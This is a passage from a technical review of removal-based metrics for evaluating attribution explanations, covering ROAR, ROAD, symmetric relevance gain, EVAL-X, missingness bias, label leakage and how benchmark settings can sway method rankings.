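SRG = (A_least − A_random) + (A_random − A_most) = A_least − A_most.

A_most and A_least are the areas when the most and the least important patches are removed first, and A_random is the score when patches are removed in random order. Higher is better. With a single removal strategy, this is the insertion-minus-deletion score that Hama and colleagues suggested, so a random explanation scores zero on average.

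Across the 40 set-ups, symmetric relevance gain produced only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Its scores were also steadier. The variance of LRP's score across the set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for the gain over random with the most important patches removed first and 0.0128 with the least important removed first.

Blücher and colleagues attribute this to A_random cancelling out of the formula. That can explain the steadier scores but not the steadier rankings, because subtracting the same number from every method's area never changes their order. A more likely reason is that methods differ more at the end with more room, so that end largely decides the combined ranking. It also tends to be the end where the set-ups agree.

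Agreement between set-ups does not establish faithfulness. Blücher and colleagues measure the consistency of rankings against the most common ranking, which could itself be wrong. The argument for symmetric relevance gain is that it makes results depend less on an arbitrary choice.

### How much does a matching removal strategy help?

The benchmark also partly tests whether metrics favour explanations that remove features the same way they do. Blücher and colleagues calculated Shapley values with four of the fillings, leaving out the diffusion model because it required too much computation, and scored each version with metrics that used the same four. The version that matched the metric scored best in six of the eight comparisons and trailed by less than 0.002 in the other two.

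The matched version's advantage varied in size. When the metric used simple inpainting, the matched version scored 0.47 on symmetric relevance gain, while the worst mismatched version, which used the mean colour, scored 0.40. When the metric used the mean colour, Shapley values based on pixels from training images scored only 0.001 below the matched version.

Even the mismatched score of 0.40 was higher than those of the best alternatives, LRP (0.35) and PredDiff (0.33). PredDiff removes one patch at a time, and here it used the same inpainting as the metric. Blücher and colleagues conclude that the removal strategy does not dominate the results. The table compares these scores with a second benchmark, which used the diffusion model and removed only the most important patches first. Both benchmarks used the standard ResNet-50 and 25 patches per image.

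| Explanation | Symmetric relevance gain, simple inpainting | Gain over random, diffusion model, most important first |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, best filling | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| PredDiff (remove one patch) | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| ArchAttribute (include one patch) | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Saliency | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |

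The reply is only partial, for three reasons. First, the mismatched Shapley values lost 0.07 from the mismatch, more than their 0.05 lead over LRP, so matching could easily decide a comparison between methods with closer scores. Second, Shapley values with the mean colour fell slightly behind LRP in the second benchmark. Third, an explanation can match a metric in more than its removal strategy. Hama and colleagues' result for insertion minus deletion suggests that symmetric relevance gain may favour Shapley values because of how they summarise v(S), whatever filling is used.

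### Missingness bias

The benchmarks disagree partly because networks react to the marks that removal leaves. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, meaning that the model makes errors because of the "missing" regions instead of using what remains. The flatworm classified as a crossword puzzle is one example. They also measured the effect over 10,000 images from ImageNet, whose classes are about equally common, so a sound classifier should spread its predictions evenly. When they blacked out a random half of each image, ResNet-50 assigned a large share of the images to a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Filling with the mean colour or with random colours had much the same effect. Blurring reduced the bias, although Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what a completely blurred photograph showed.

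A vision transformer that left out the missing patches kept its predictions evenly spread across classes, and the removal test separated the explanations. Jain and colleagues ranked the patches with four LIME-style explanations and removed the top ones. The transformer's own explanation changed its predictions fastest, followed by the explanation of an identical transformer trained from a different random start. A ResNet's explanation and a random one had little effect. We would expect this order if the test measured faithfulness to that transformer. This is stronger evidence than agreement between set-ups, because the expected order depends on which model each explanation describes, not on other removal tests. On the ResNet-50, the same kind of test had not separated the explanations at all.

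A model's built-in handling of missing features does not always reduce missingness bias, which Sridhar and colleagues measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frequencies of the predicted classes with and without removal. On two medical tables, they found that XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, could become more biased when they used its built-in handling of missing values. Their correction leaves the model unchanged and adds a linear layer to its outputs, which they train to recover the original prediction from inputs with random parts missing. This often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model did. Jain and colleagues had found that retraining helps ResNet-50, and *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model for the same purpose.

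Sridhar and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected brain-scan model had better sufficiency. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the added layer learns to preserve the original prediction when parts of the input are removed. The probability should therefore fall less regardless of which parts remain, and a random explanation would probably score better too. Their bias measure compares only overall class frequencies, so a model could score well on it while misclassifying many individual scans.

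### Scattered pixels and solid regions

The pattern of the removed pixels itself affects the score. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked the pixels of ImageNet photographs one by one and tracked the class score of VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Masking random pixels initially lowered the score faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Taken at face value, this result would mean that random pixels matter more to the network than those Grad-CAM selects.

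Wang and Wang noticed that the explanations that did best resembled random masking in choosing isolated pixels. Methods based on raw or modified gradients choose such pixels, while Grad-CAM chooses solid regions. To separate the effect of the pixels' position from that of their pattern, they took the top N pixels according to Grad-CAM and masked n of them at random, so that the masked pixels were scattered within the area Grad-CAM ranked highest. This lowered the score more than either Grad-CAM's own order or fully random masking. The difference from Grad-CAM was greatest when they had masked about half of the N pixels, and it disappeared as they masked the rest and the region became solid.

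The result suggests that both the location and the scatter of the pixels matter. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they could not vary one without slightly changing the other, since a random half of the top N pixels includes some that Grad-CAM ranks lower. But if Grad-CAM's order were right and only information mattered, those lower-ranked pixels should have weakened the effect. The experiment gives a reason to remove patches instead of single pixels, as Blücher and colleagues did in most of their set-ups, and to be careful when a deletion test scores a speckled heat map above a smooth one.

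### A stable ranking on unfamiliar images

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues tested a wider range of methods and replacements, calculating deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images with one ResNet-50 and 11 replacement strategies. The replacements included single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels, and images with scrambled spatial frequencies. The deletion ranking changed markedly with the replacement, as their propositions about linear models would suggest.

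The insertion ranking looked much more stable. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was for the network, using the distance between its internal representation and that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the area under the deletion curve came from images still close to the training data. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion favours whichever explanation gets the network away from the unfamiliar starting image in the fewest steps. The rankings may then agree across replacements because they all reward that ability, which is different from identifying what the network used in the original photograph.

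Strange-looking images can still affect deletion scores, despite the 80% figure. Area builds up where the output is high, which in a deletion test is mainly at the start, while the photograph is almost intact. Any curve that falls quickly will therefore have most of its area there. But explanations differ in how soon the output falls, and a strange-looking image can cause that fall. Wang and Wang's random pixels caused it within the first part of the curve.

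The two large benchmarks also differ on which end of the ranking is more stable. Insertion corresponds to removing the least important features first, and Blücher and colleagues found more rankings at that end (23, compared with 17). They varied the network and the patch size as well as the filling, which may account for the difference. When Picard and colleagues repeated their test on a vision transformer, with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations, the insertion ranking became less stable too, so insertion is not stable in general.

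### The trade-off between removing information and keeping the image familiar

Picard and colleagues argue that a good replacement must remove the information in a region and keep the altered image close to the training data. They measure how much information is removed by how far the network's raw class scores fall. None of the standard replacements met both requirements, and those that removed more information also pushed the images further out of distribution. Most were also not neutral, since the network often assigned an image made only of the replacement to some class with high confidence.

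*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* had offered a way around this in 2021. The proposal multiplies the class probability at each deletion step by a weight for how in-distribution the image is, so that unreliable steps count for less:

Deletion⁺ = ∫ p(class | image with fraction θ removed) × s(θ) dθ, from θ = 0 to 1.

But lower deletion scores are better, and the formula does not divide by the total weight. An explanation that quickly makes the image unfamiliar therefore gets small weights, which shrink the area and improve the score. A weighted average would avoid this particular problem.

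Picard and colleagues propose tailoring the replacement image to the network being tested. They start with an image whose spatial frequencies have the average strengths found in the dataset, then adjust only how these frequencies line up to bring the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. If all these activations reach zero, the class scores depend only on the constants in the last layer, so the image gives the network no evidence for any class. The resulting images looked very different for different networks, which supports the claim that no single colour is neutral for all of them. This replacement did better than the standard ones on both measures taken together.

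Some of that success follows from the design. An image with zero activations has low class scores almost by definition, and its distance to the nearest training image can't exceed the smallest activation size in the training data. The design makes only the complete replacement image neutral, but most images on a deletion curve are photographs with pieces of that image pasted in. Scoring better on the two measures is a reason to try the replacement, but it does not show that the resulting rankings are more faithful. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation may also fail to find the best image.

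They do not think symmetric relevance gain solves the problem either, because its rankings were as unstable as those of deletion and insertion when they tested 12 attribution methods with 10 replacements. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues saw more agreement because their replacements removed relatively little information. That is plausible, but the larger number of methods may also have contributed to the difference. A ranking of seven entries has 5,040 possible orders and a ranking of twelve has about 479 million, so exact agreement is harder with more methods, particularly if several have similar scores. Symmetric relevance gain reduces the influence of the random-order score, but two different versions of v(S) can still disagree about which features matter.

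### What inpainting fixes and what it introduces

Inpainting may avoid the trade-off by filling the gap with something realistic, and in Blücher and colleagues' tests the diffusion model kept the network's outputs the most reliable. Picard and colleagues nevertheless reject it as a general replacement, using the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation ranks the snow first. When the test removes the snow, the inpainting model fills the gap to match the husky and the remaining snow, which puts the snow back. The output barely falls, so the correct explanation gets a poor deletion score. If the test removes the dog instead, the inpainting model may replace it with more snow, adding evidence for the class.

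In another example, one explanation selected pixels at random and the other selected them in a structured way. The diffusion model rebuilt an image with the same content from either set of remaining pixels, and both explanations received the same deletion score.

Inpainting approximates conditional removal, so the snow behaves like the kilograms and pounds in the earlier table. If the rest of the photograph implies snow, removing some of it takes away no information about the scene, even though the classifier depends on it. The restored snow is a problem only for a user who wants to know which pixels the classifier used. If the network still recognizes the image after inpainting, the filling method does better on the random-order score but worse on Picard and colleagues' measure of information removal.

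*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) takes a similar approach with language models, replacing words with generated text that is in-distribution for the model under test. Different text generators led to consistent results, while other ways of replacing words did not. This consistency has the same limit as it does for images, because generators that fill gaps from context can all restore the same removed clue.

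### Choosing the settings to get a result

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how far researchers could steer a result by choosing the settings. They compared LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP with a deletion-type score, for which lower is better. On MNIST, Saliency scored best when they replaced pixels with uniform noise (20.23, against 25.19 for LRP), but LRP scored best when they used blur (19.31, against 22.96 for Saliency). Both replacements are common in papers, so neither choice would have looked suspicious.

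They then searched 18 combinations of common settings: three sizes for the group of pixels removed at each step, three replacements (blur and two kinds of noise), and attributions with or without normalisation. On a dataset of small chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia, each of the three methods came first under at least one combination.

| Method | Standard settings | Chosen to favour LRP | Chosen to favour Saliency | Chosen to favour KernelSHAP |
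|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 21.31 | 43.53 | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| Saliency | 23.28 | 47.42 | 19.61 | 19.95 |
| KernelSHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | 19.55 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, and some of the differences are small. The overall level of the scores changes between columns, probably because removing fewer pixels at a time creates more steps to add up. Similarly, LRP's score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86 when they improved it without regard to the other methods, but part of that drop may come from having fewer steps in the curve. The reversals within a column are better evidence of manipulation, because all the methods in a column share the same settings.

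On ImageNet, Saliency came first under the standard settings and in all three searches, but it had the worst average rank of the three methods when Wickstrøm and colleagues averaged over all the settings. Other settings must therefore have favoured its competitors. The search missed them because it maximised one method's advantage over the sum of the other methods' scores, rather than looking for a setting in which that method came first.

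They propose this average, the Mean Resilience Rank, as a remedy. The evaluator ranks the methods under every acceptable setting and averages the ranks, so a method has to do well across settings to come out on top. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41, where 0 is the best rank. The standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.31, so LRP's lead over KernelSHAP means little.

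Averaging over settings makes it harder to hide an unfavourable one, but someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable. Adding several similar kinds of noise to the list would give noise more weight than blur. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a badly chosen list could even increase the scope for manipulation. The ranks also depend on which methods are compared, and the amount of computation grows quickly with each added method or setting. A more fundamental problem is that the settings may measure different things. In the model f = 2a + b, b matters more relative to zero and a matters more relative to the mean, so averaging the two rankings would produce a tie, which is wrong for both comparisons.

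An easier safeguard is to choose the main setting before seeing the results. The evaluation of *MambaLIFT* (2026), an attribution method for the image model VMamba, fixes mean-colour replacement in advance, measures the gap between the curves for the most and the least important pixels on 1,000 images, and then repeats the test with blur on the same explanations. This prevents a choice based on the results, although a setting fixed in advance can still favour one method.

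## Metrics that retrain the model or train it for missing features

The metrics in this section train a model on inputs with missing features, so that unfamiliar inputs don't distort the results as they do in ordinary deletion tests. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on altered photographs reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% for one trained and tested on intact photographs. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, but the original network could no longer use it.

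### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues built this retraining into a metric called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model and use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on each altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
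4. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing the same share of pixels at random.

Lower accuracy is better, because it means the explanation identified pixels the new model needed. Hooker and colleagues also compared each method with a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by the edges in the picture without using the model. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three photograph datasets, removing the top pixels in one version and keeping them in another. This produced 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

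Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a modified gradient method) did worse than random removal on every dataset and at every level of removal, and no better than the Sobel filter. SmoothGrad didn't beat random removal either. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the estimate from each noisy copy of the image before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of these estimates. Both discard the sign of the scores, which affects their performance.

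Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which helped predict the label. They fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed features in that order, so the bad ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total.

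The formula for these data suggests another reason for the early fall. All 16 features also contain a shared source of noise. A linear model can use the 12 signal-free features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four, and a least-squares fit generally gives them weights that do this. The original model therefore used these features, and removing them harmed its predictions. A retrained model can instead cancel the noise by comparing the four signal features with one another. The check confirms that ROAR finds the features needed to predict the label, but a particular model may not use the same ones.

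### What a retrained model measures

In ROAR, the value function v is the accuracy of a new model trained on the altered inputs. This resembles the removal strategy that trains a separate model for every feature set, except that the removed pixels differ from image to image. The original model affects the result only through the ranking, so ROAR measures how well a new model can predict the label from the altered data, not how the original model responds to losing a feature.

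The difference is clearest with redundant features. This example adds a column of house numbers, which are unrelated to weight, to the earlier table of weights in both kilograms and pounds. The label records whether the person is heavier than the median, and the original model uses only the kilograms. The table below assumes marginal removal for the original model, so that model's accuracy falls to 50% once the kilograms are removed.

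| Ranking | Original model, top 1 removed | Original model, top 2 removed | Retrained, top 1 removed | Retrained, top 2 removed | Retrained on the top 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilograms, pounds, house number | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Kilograms, house number, pounds | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pounds, kilograms, house number | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| House number, pounds, kilograms | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

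Two rankings correctly put the kilograms first. ROAR gives one of them the same score as a ranking that starts with the pounds, and the other the same score as a ranking that starts with the house number. Hooker and colleagues recognise that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and they recommend testing several removal levels to find where it drops. Testing several levels does not help here, because the order kilograms, house number, pounds gives the same accuracy at every level as the order house number, pounds, kilograms.

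The last column shows the results when the new model trains only on the top feature. The house number now does badly, as it should, but kilograms and pounds still tie.

### How the shape of a gap reveals the class

Retraining also makes leakage possible. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation ranks the object's pixels first, so the test removes the object and leaves a grey patch in its place. A retrained model can learn that a patch on the left means "left". Its accuracy then stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

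They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let Y be the class, M the mask that records which pixels the test removed, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(Y; x′) = I(Y; x′ | M) + I(Y; M) − I(Y; M | x′).

The left side is the information the altered image contains about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained model can be. On the right, I(Y; x′ | M) is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. I(Y; M) is the information in the mask, and I(Y; M | x′) is the part of it that a model cannot recover from the altered image.

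In the left-or-right example, if the background contains no information about the class, the remaining pixels contribute 0 bits and the mask contains 1 bit. If the test fills the gap with a recognisable grey, the model can infer the mask from the image, so the last term is 0 and the total is 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling blends in so well that the gap can't be detected, the last term is 1 bit and the total is 0. The retrained model can then only guess, so the explanation correctly gets a good score.

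The effect is large on real photographs. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

They therefore fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving 1/6 to each direct neighbour and 1/12 to each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve for all the missing values together. They then add a little noise. A network trained to spot filled pixels found nearly all of them when they were filled with a constant, but made far more mistakes when they were filled with this noisy average.

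The new filling made the results more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when a constant replaced the removed pixels, and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also changed the rankings much less. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were. Rong and colleagues concluded that they could skip retraining, and called the resulting metric ROAD, for "remove and debias". It took 33 seconds on one graphics card, while ROAR took 65 minutes.

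Without retraining, ROAD is a deletion test on the original model with a better method of filling in the removed features. The model cannot learn what the masks mean, but it may still react to their shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) smoothed the explanations' heat maps without using the model, and found that this improved their ROAD scores in most comparisons. It argues that smoothing cannot add information about the model, so the improvement must come from the shape of the masks.

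That argument is not quite complete, because smoothing can also remove random errors from a noisy heat map and so improve its ranking. But the way ROAD fills in removed pixels gives a reason to suspect that the shape of the removed regions affects the score. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 are strongly correlated (0.89), so the filling can largely restore an isolated pixel from the pixels around it, but not the middle of a large gap. Following a smooth heat map removes solid regions, which would do more damage than following a speckled one even if both maps identified the right part of the picture.

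### Negative scores that survive removal

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, give a different reason why popular methods score poorly on ROAR. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so those with large negative scores remain until the end. These pixels count against the predicted class, but a retrained model may learn to use them as evidence for it.

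Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs each of cats, dogs and birds, and an ear shape appears in 30 of the cats and 70 of the dogs. A model that sees this shape should favour "dog", so the shape gets a positive score in the dog photographs and a negative one in the cat photographs. ROAR removes the shape from the dog photographs but leaves it in the cat photographs, so the retrained model can treat it as proof of a cat. The information the shape carries about whether the animal is a cat rises from about 0.002 to 0.175 bits.

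Cai and colleagues state a theorem that such information always increases, but their proof relies on an approximation and the result does not hold in every case. If the shape appears in 10 cats and all 100 dogs, its absence rules out a dog. Removing the shape from the dogs destroys that clue, and the information about cats falls from 0.125 to 0.054 bits. Such information can increase, but the size of the effect depends on the data.

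A feature that supports a class can get a negative score. If a patch adds 1 to the raw score for "cat" and 2 to the raw score for "dog", the probability of "cat" goes down, because the probabilities must add up to 1. When features are removed from a photograph of a cat, parts of the cat can therefore remain.

One remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. This fits Hooker and colleagues' results, in which the two successful methods had no negative scores. Squaring the other methods' scores also lifted those methods slightly above random removal, though the averaging over noisy copies brought a much larger gain.

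Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test. Keep-and-retrain removes the lowest-ranked pixels, trains a new model on the top-ranked ones, and treats higher accuracy as a sign of a better explanation. Keep-and-fine-tune saves time by briefly training the original model on a fifth of the altered images. The fastest version uses a tenth of the images and adjusts only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's features into class scores. It takes about a hundredth of the time of keep-and-retrain.

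The table shows accuracies (in per cent) after they removed 90% of the pixels. STL10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Data | Explanation | ROAR (lower is better) | Keep and retrain (higher is better) | Keep and fine-tune (higher is better) | Keep and fine-tune the head (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 78.62 | 78.62 | 55.95 | 32.87 |
| MNIST | SmoothGrad | 89.30 | 97.34 | 94.77 | 74.22 |
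| MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 97.02 | 98.99 | 98.95 | 96.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 63.34 | 63.34 | 42.17 | 19.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothGrad | 84.16 | 83.45 | 62.52 | 23.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 79.54 | 83.86 | 69.99 | 31.57 |
| STL10 | Random | 60.19 | 60.19 | 33.86 | 15.30 |
| STL10 | SmoothGrad | 65.85 | 62.71 | 37.01 | 19.59 |
| STL10 | Integrated Gradients | 60.66 | 71.99 | 42.57 | 36.26 |

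ROAR again ranks every method below random removal. All the keep versions rank Integrated Gradients first and random last. Cai and colleagues take this as support for the keep versions, because they expected Integrated Gradients to do best on theoretical grounds. But one reason they give for that expectation is that the reference input used by Integrated Gradients also defines what "missing" means in the test. The agreement may therefore come partly from the method and the test removing features in the same way.

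At 90% removal, the first two columns of accuracies compare a model trained on the 10% of pixels that the explanation ranks lowest (ROAR) with one trained on the 10% that it ranks highest (keep-and-retrain). For SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10, the lowest-ranked pixels gave slightly better accuracy than the highest-ranked ones, and both did about 20 points better than random pixels. Beating random pixels in the keep test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has found the features that support a prediction. Both ends of the ranking may hold informative pixels, or the masks themselves may reveal the class. The evidence is stronger for Integrated Gradients on STL10, where accuracy was 71.99% with the highest-ranked pixels and 60.66% with the lowest-ranked ones.

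Hooker and colleagues had already found that keeping the top pixels hardly separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the wide separation under ROAR came from mixing signed and unsigned scores, so that separation was a poor standard of comparison.

On ImageNet, their fast version gave Integrated Gradients about the same score as random pixels for the vision transformer SwinT, although Integrated Gradients had worked well on ResNet-50. They suggest that opposing effects may cancel along the path from the reference to the image. For example, in the model (x₁ − x₂)², moving in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) never changes the output, so both features score zero even though changing either one alone would change the output. Averaging over noisy paths restored Integrated Gradients' performance, which supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

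### Explanations that encode the answer

Masks can reveal the class by accident, but a trained explanation method can also learn to encode the class in them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined methods that train two networks together: a selector that picks a few features of each input, and a predictor that guesses the label from those features. On handwritten digits, one such method, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image. The brightness of one pixel cannot identify a digit, but the selector processes the whole image, so it can classify the digit itself and encode the answer in the pixel's position, using a different position for each of the ten digits.

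Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum. The explanation never shows both features, yet a model trained on its selections can always predict the label correctly. The last column gives the label's true probability given only the value shown, ignoring how the explanation selected it.

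| Features | What the explanation shows | Label | Probability of the label, for a model trained on the selections | Probability of the label, from the shown value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | First feature is 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | Second feature is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | Second feature is 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

ROAR and keep-and-retrain train models on inputs that the explanation has altered, so those models can learn this kind of code. Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to prevent this. They train one new model on the true labels while hiding a random set of features in each input, half of them on average. Which features are hidden during training has no relation to the input, so the model cannot learn a code from them. Ideally, it gives the probabilities in the last column. Covert and colleagues used the same kind of model in their third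 evaluation of the digit explanations.

When EVAL-X scored the single pixels that L2X selected, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to guessing among ten digits. Accuracy for REAL-X, the explanation method introduced with EVAL-X, fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. However, REAL-X trains its predictor with the same random removal of features as EVAL-X.

A code can also omit a feature that matters. Jethani and colleagues generated data in which feature 11 decided which of two formulas produced the label. L2X could omit feature 11 because its choice of the other features indicated to the predictor which formula applied. In one dataset, L2X selected feature 11 for 24% of inputs, while REAL-X always selected it.

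### Checking EVAL-X against 2,048 models

A single model has to handle every possible combination of missing features, which may be too much to learn. Jethani and colleagues tested this on their artificial data, where 11 features give 2,048 subsets. They trained a separate model for each subset and also used these models to score the explanations. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.

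EVAL-X gave slightly lower values than the separate models throughout. In the dataset with the largest gaps, REAL-X scored 0.774 under EVAL-X and 0.798 under the separate models. The pattern across methods stayed broadly the same, as the paper reports, but L2X and INVASE changed order in that dataset. L2X led by 0.742 to 0.740 under EVAL-X and trailed by 0.759 to 0.767 under the separate models. Small differences in EVAL-X scores are therefore little evidence that one method is better than another.

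The check also doesn't show how well EVAL-X works on images. With 784 pixels, each hidden with probability one half, nearly every training image keeps about half of its pixels. The training data almost never includes an image with one visible pixel, so the 11.4% for L2X was measured on inputs unlike those EVAL-X was trained on. It is still safe to conclude that L2X used a code, because a single pixel's brightness could not support 96% accuracy under any evaluation.

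### Choosing features with the label in mind

Training a model with randomly missing features stops it from learning to infer the label from which features were selected, but the selection can still favor evidence for the true label. For example, suppose a disease affects half of patients, and two tests for it are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other. An explanation method with access to the true label shows only the test that best supports that label. If the tests disagree about a sick patient, it shows the positive one. An ideal EVAL-X model then gives an 80% probability that the patient is sick, although the probability given both tests is 50%.

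The effect holds on average over all patients. The average log loss is 0.374 when the model is given both tests and 0.279 when it is given only the selected test, so it predicts better with less information.

*Don't be fooled* proves that this advantage can arise for class-dependent explanations, which change with the class one asks about. Most popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, give explanations of this kind. In the paper's clinical example, dropping the word "denies" from "pt denies chest pain" could make a patient's readmission look 80% likely when the whole note supports only 55%.

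Explaining the model's predicted class instead of the true label solves part of the problem. The prediction depends only on the input, so the choice of features cannot add information that the input lacks. The paper proves that, with an ideal evaluation model, such explanations cannot score higher than the full input on average. They can still make the predicted class look too likely for an individual patient.

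When they used the true label, many class-dependent methods did better with some of the features than with all of them on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital notes. An imperfect evaluation model could also cause this. As a control, the paper used explanations that aim to preserve the probabilities of all classes, where any such gain must come from error in the evaluation model. Their gain was smaller, so leakage probably accounts for most of the difference.

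*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that EVAL-X can miss a deliberate attempt of this kind. The paper's explanations for film reviews used the model's predicted labels but no other access to the model. With ten words per review, they reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, too high for the metric to flag them as a code. A word such as "terrible" predicts a negative review, so it raises the EVAL-X score whether or not the model used it.

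According to Oosterhuis and colleagues, feature selection avoids leakage if and only if the probability of selecting a set of features depends only on the values of the features in that set. Ordinary attributions rarely meet this condition, because whether a pixel ranks in the top ten depends on the scores of all the other pixels. Oosterhuis and colleagues meet it by selecting features in steps, basing each choice only on the values already revealed. Their method suits models built to explain themselves, but it can't remove leakage from a heat map produced by an existing method.

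### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid leakage by choosing patches without looking at the image or the explanation. For their in-domain single-deletion score, they divide each photograph into 16 patches and fine-tune the model on the ordinary training set, with one random patch set to zero in half of the images. They then delete each patch in turn and record how far the raw score of the correct class falls. The single-deletion score is the rank correlation between these drops and the explanation's total score for each patch, with a maximum of 1.

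Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours, but the same model can then be used to test any number of explanations. It also seems to stay close to the original. The probabilities the two models gave the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. Accuracy on intact images rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. With the most damaging patch deleted from each image, the fine-tuned model classified 54.0% of images correctly, compared with 41.9% for the original. This suggests that fine-tuning reduced the missingness bias described earlier.

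Integrated Gradients with a uniform-noise reference was the best general-purpose method for the ResNet-50, but it scored only 0.25. It beat the version with a zero reference even though the test itself used zeros as the replacement. Changing the replacement to noise or blur, and fine-tuning again, left the ranking of methods almost the same (correlations of 0.99 and 0.96).

The metric also measures the effect of removing one patch, as some explanations do. Occlusion with the same patches and the same fine-tuned model would therefore score exactly 1, whether or not it described how patches work together. As with max(x₁, x₂) earlier, two patches count as unimportant if either one suffices for the prediction. Hesse and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that every explanation has to simplify and that no single degree of simplification is correct. The focus on single patches also helps explain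 the score of 0.797 for BagNet-33, a network that combines evidence from small parts of the image and so has few interactions between patches.

Signed scores usually did better here than absolute ones, the opposite of the pattern under ROAR. The two tests treat negative evidence differently. Hesse and colleagues compare each score with a drop that can itself be negative, so the sign helps. Under ROAR, removing any pixel that could help a new model improves the result, even if that pixel counted against the original prediction.

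### Tests on explanations with a known order

*F-Fidelity* also fine-tunes the model, and it adds a way to check the metric itself. It takes the output of one explanation method and randomly disturbs it by increasing amounts. More disturbance makes the explanation less faithful, so the correct ranking is known in advance and a good metric should recover it. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity's rankings were closer to the correct one than those of existing metrics.

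Like Jain and colleagues' test on transformers, this check does not take the expected order from another removal test. But all the explanations come from the same original, so the check shows only whether a metric can detect added noise. It does not show whether the metric would favour SHAP over Integrated Gradients because SHAP and the metric remove features in the same way.

F-Fidelity can also estimate how many features a true explanation should contain, if the explanation being scored ranks features faithfully. The other metrics in this section leave the evaluator to choose that number.

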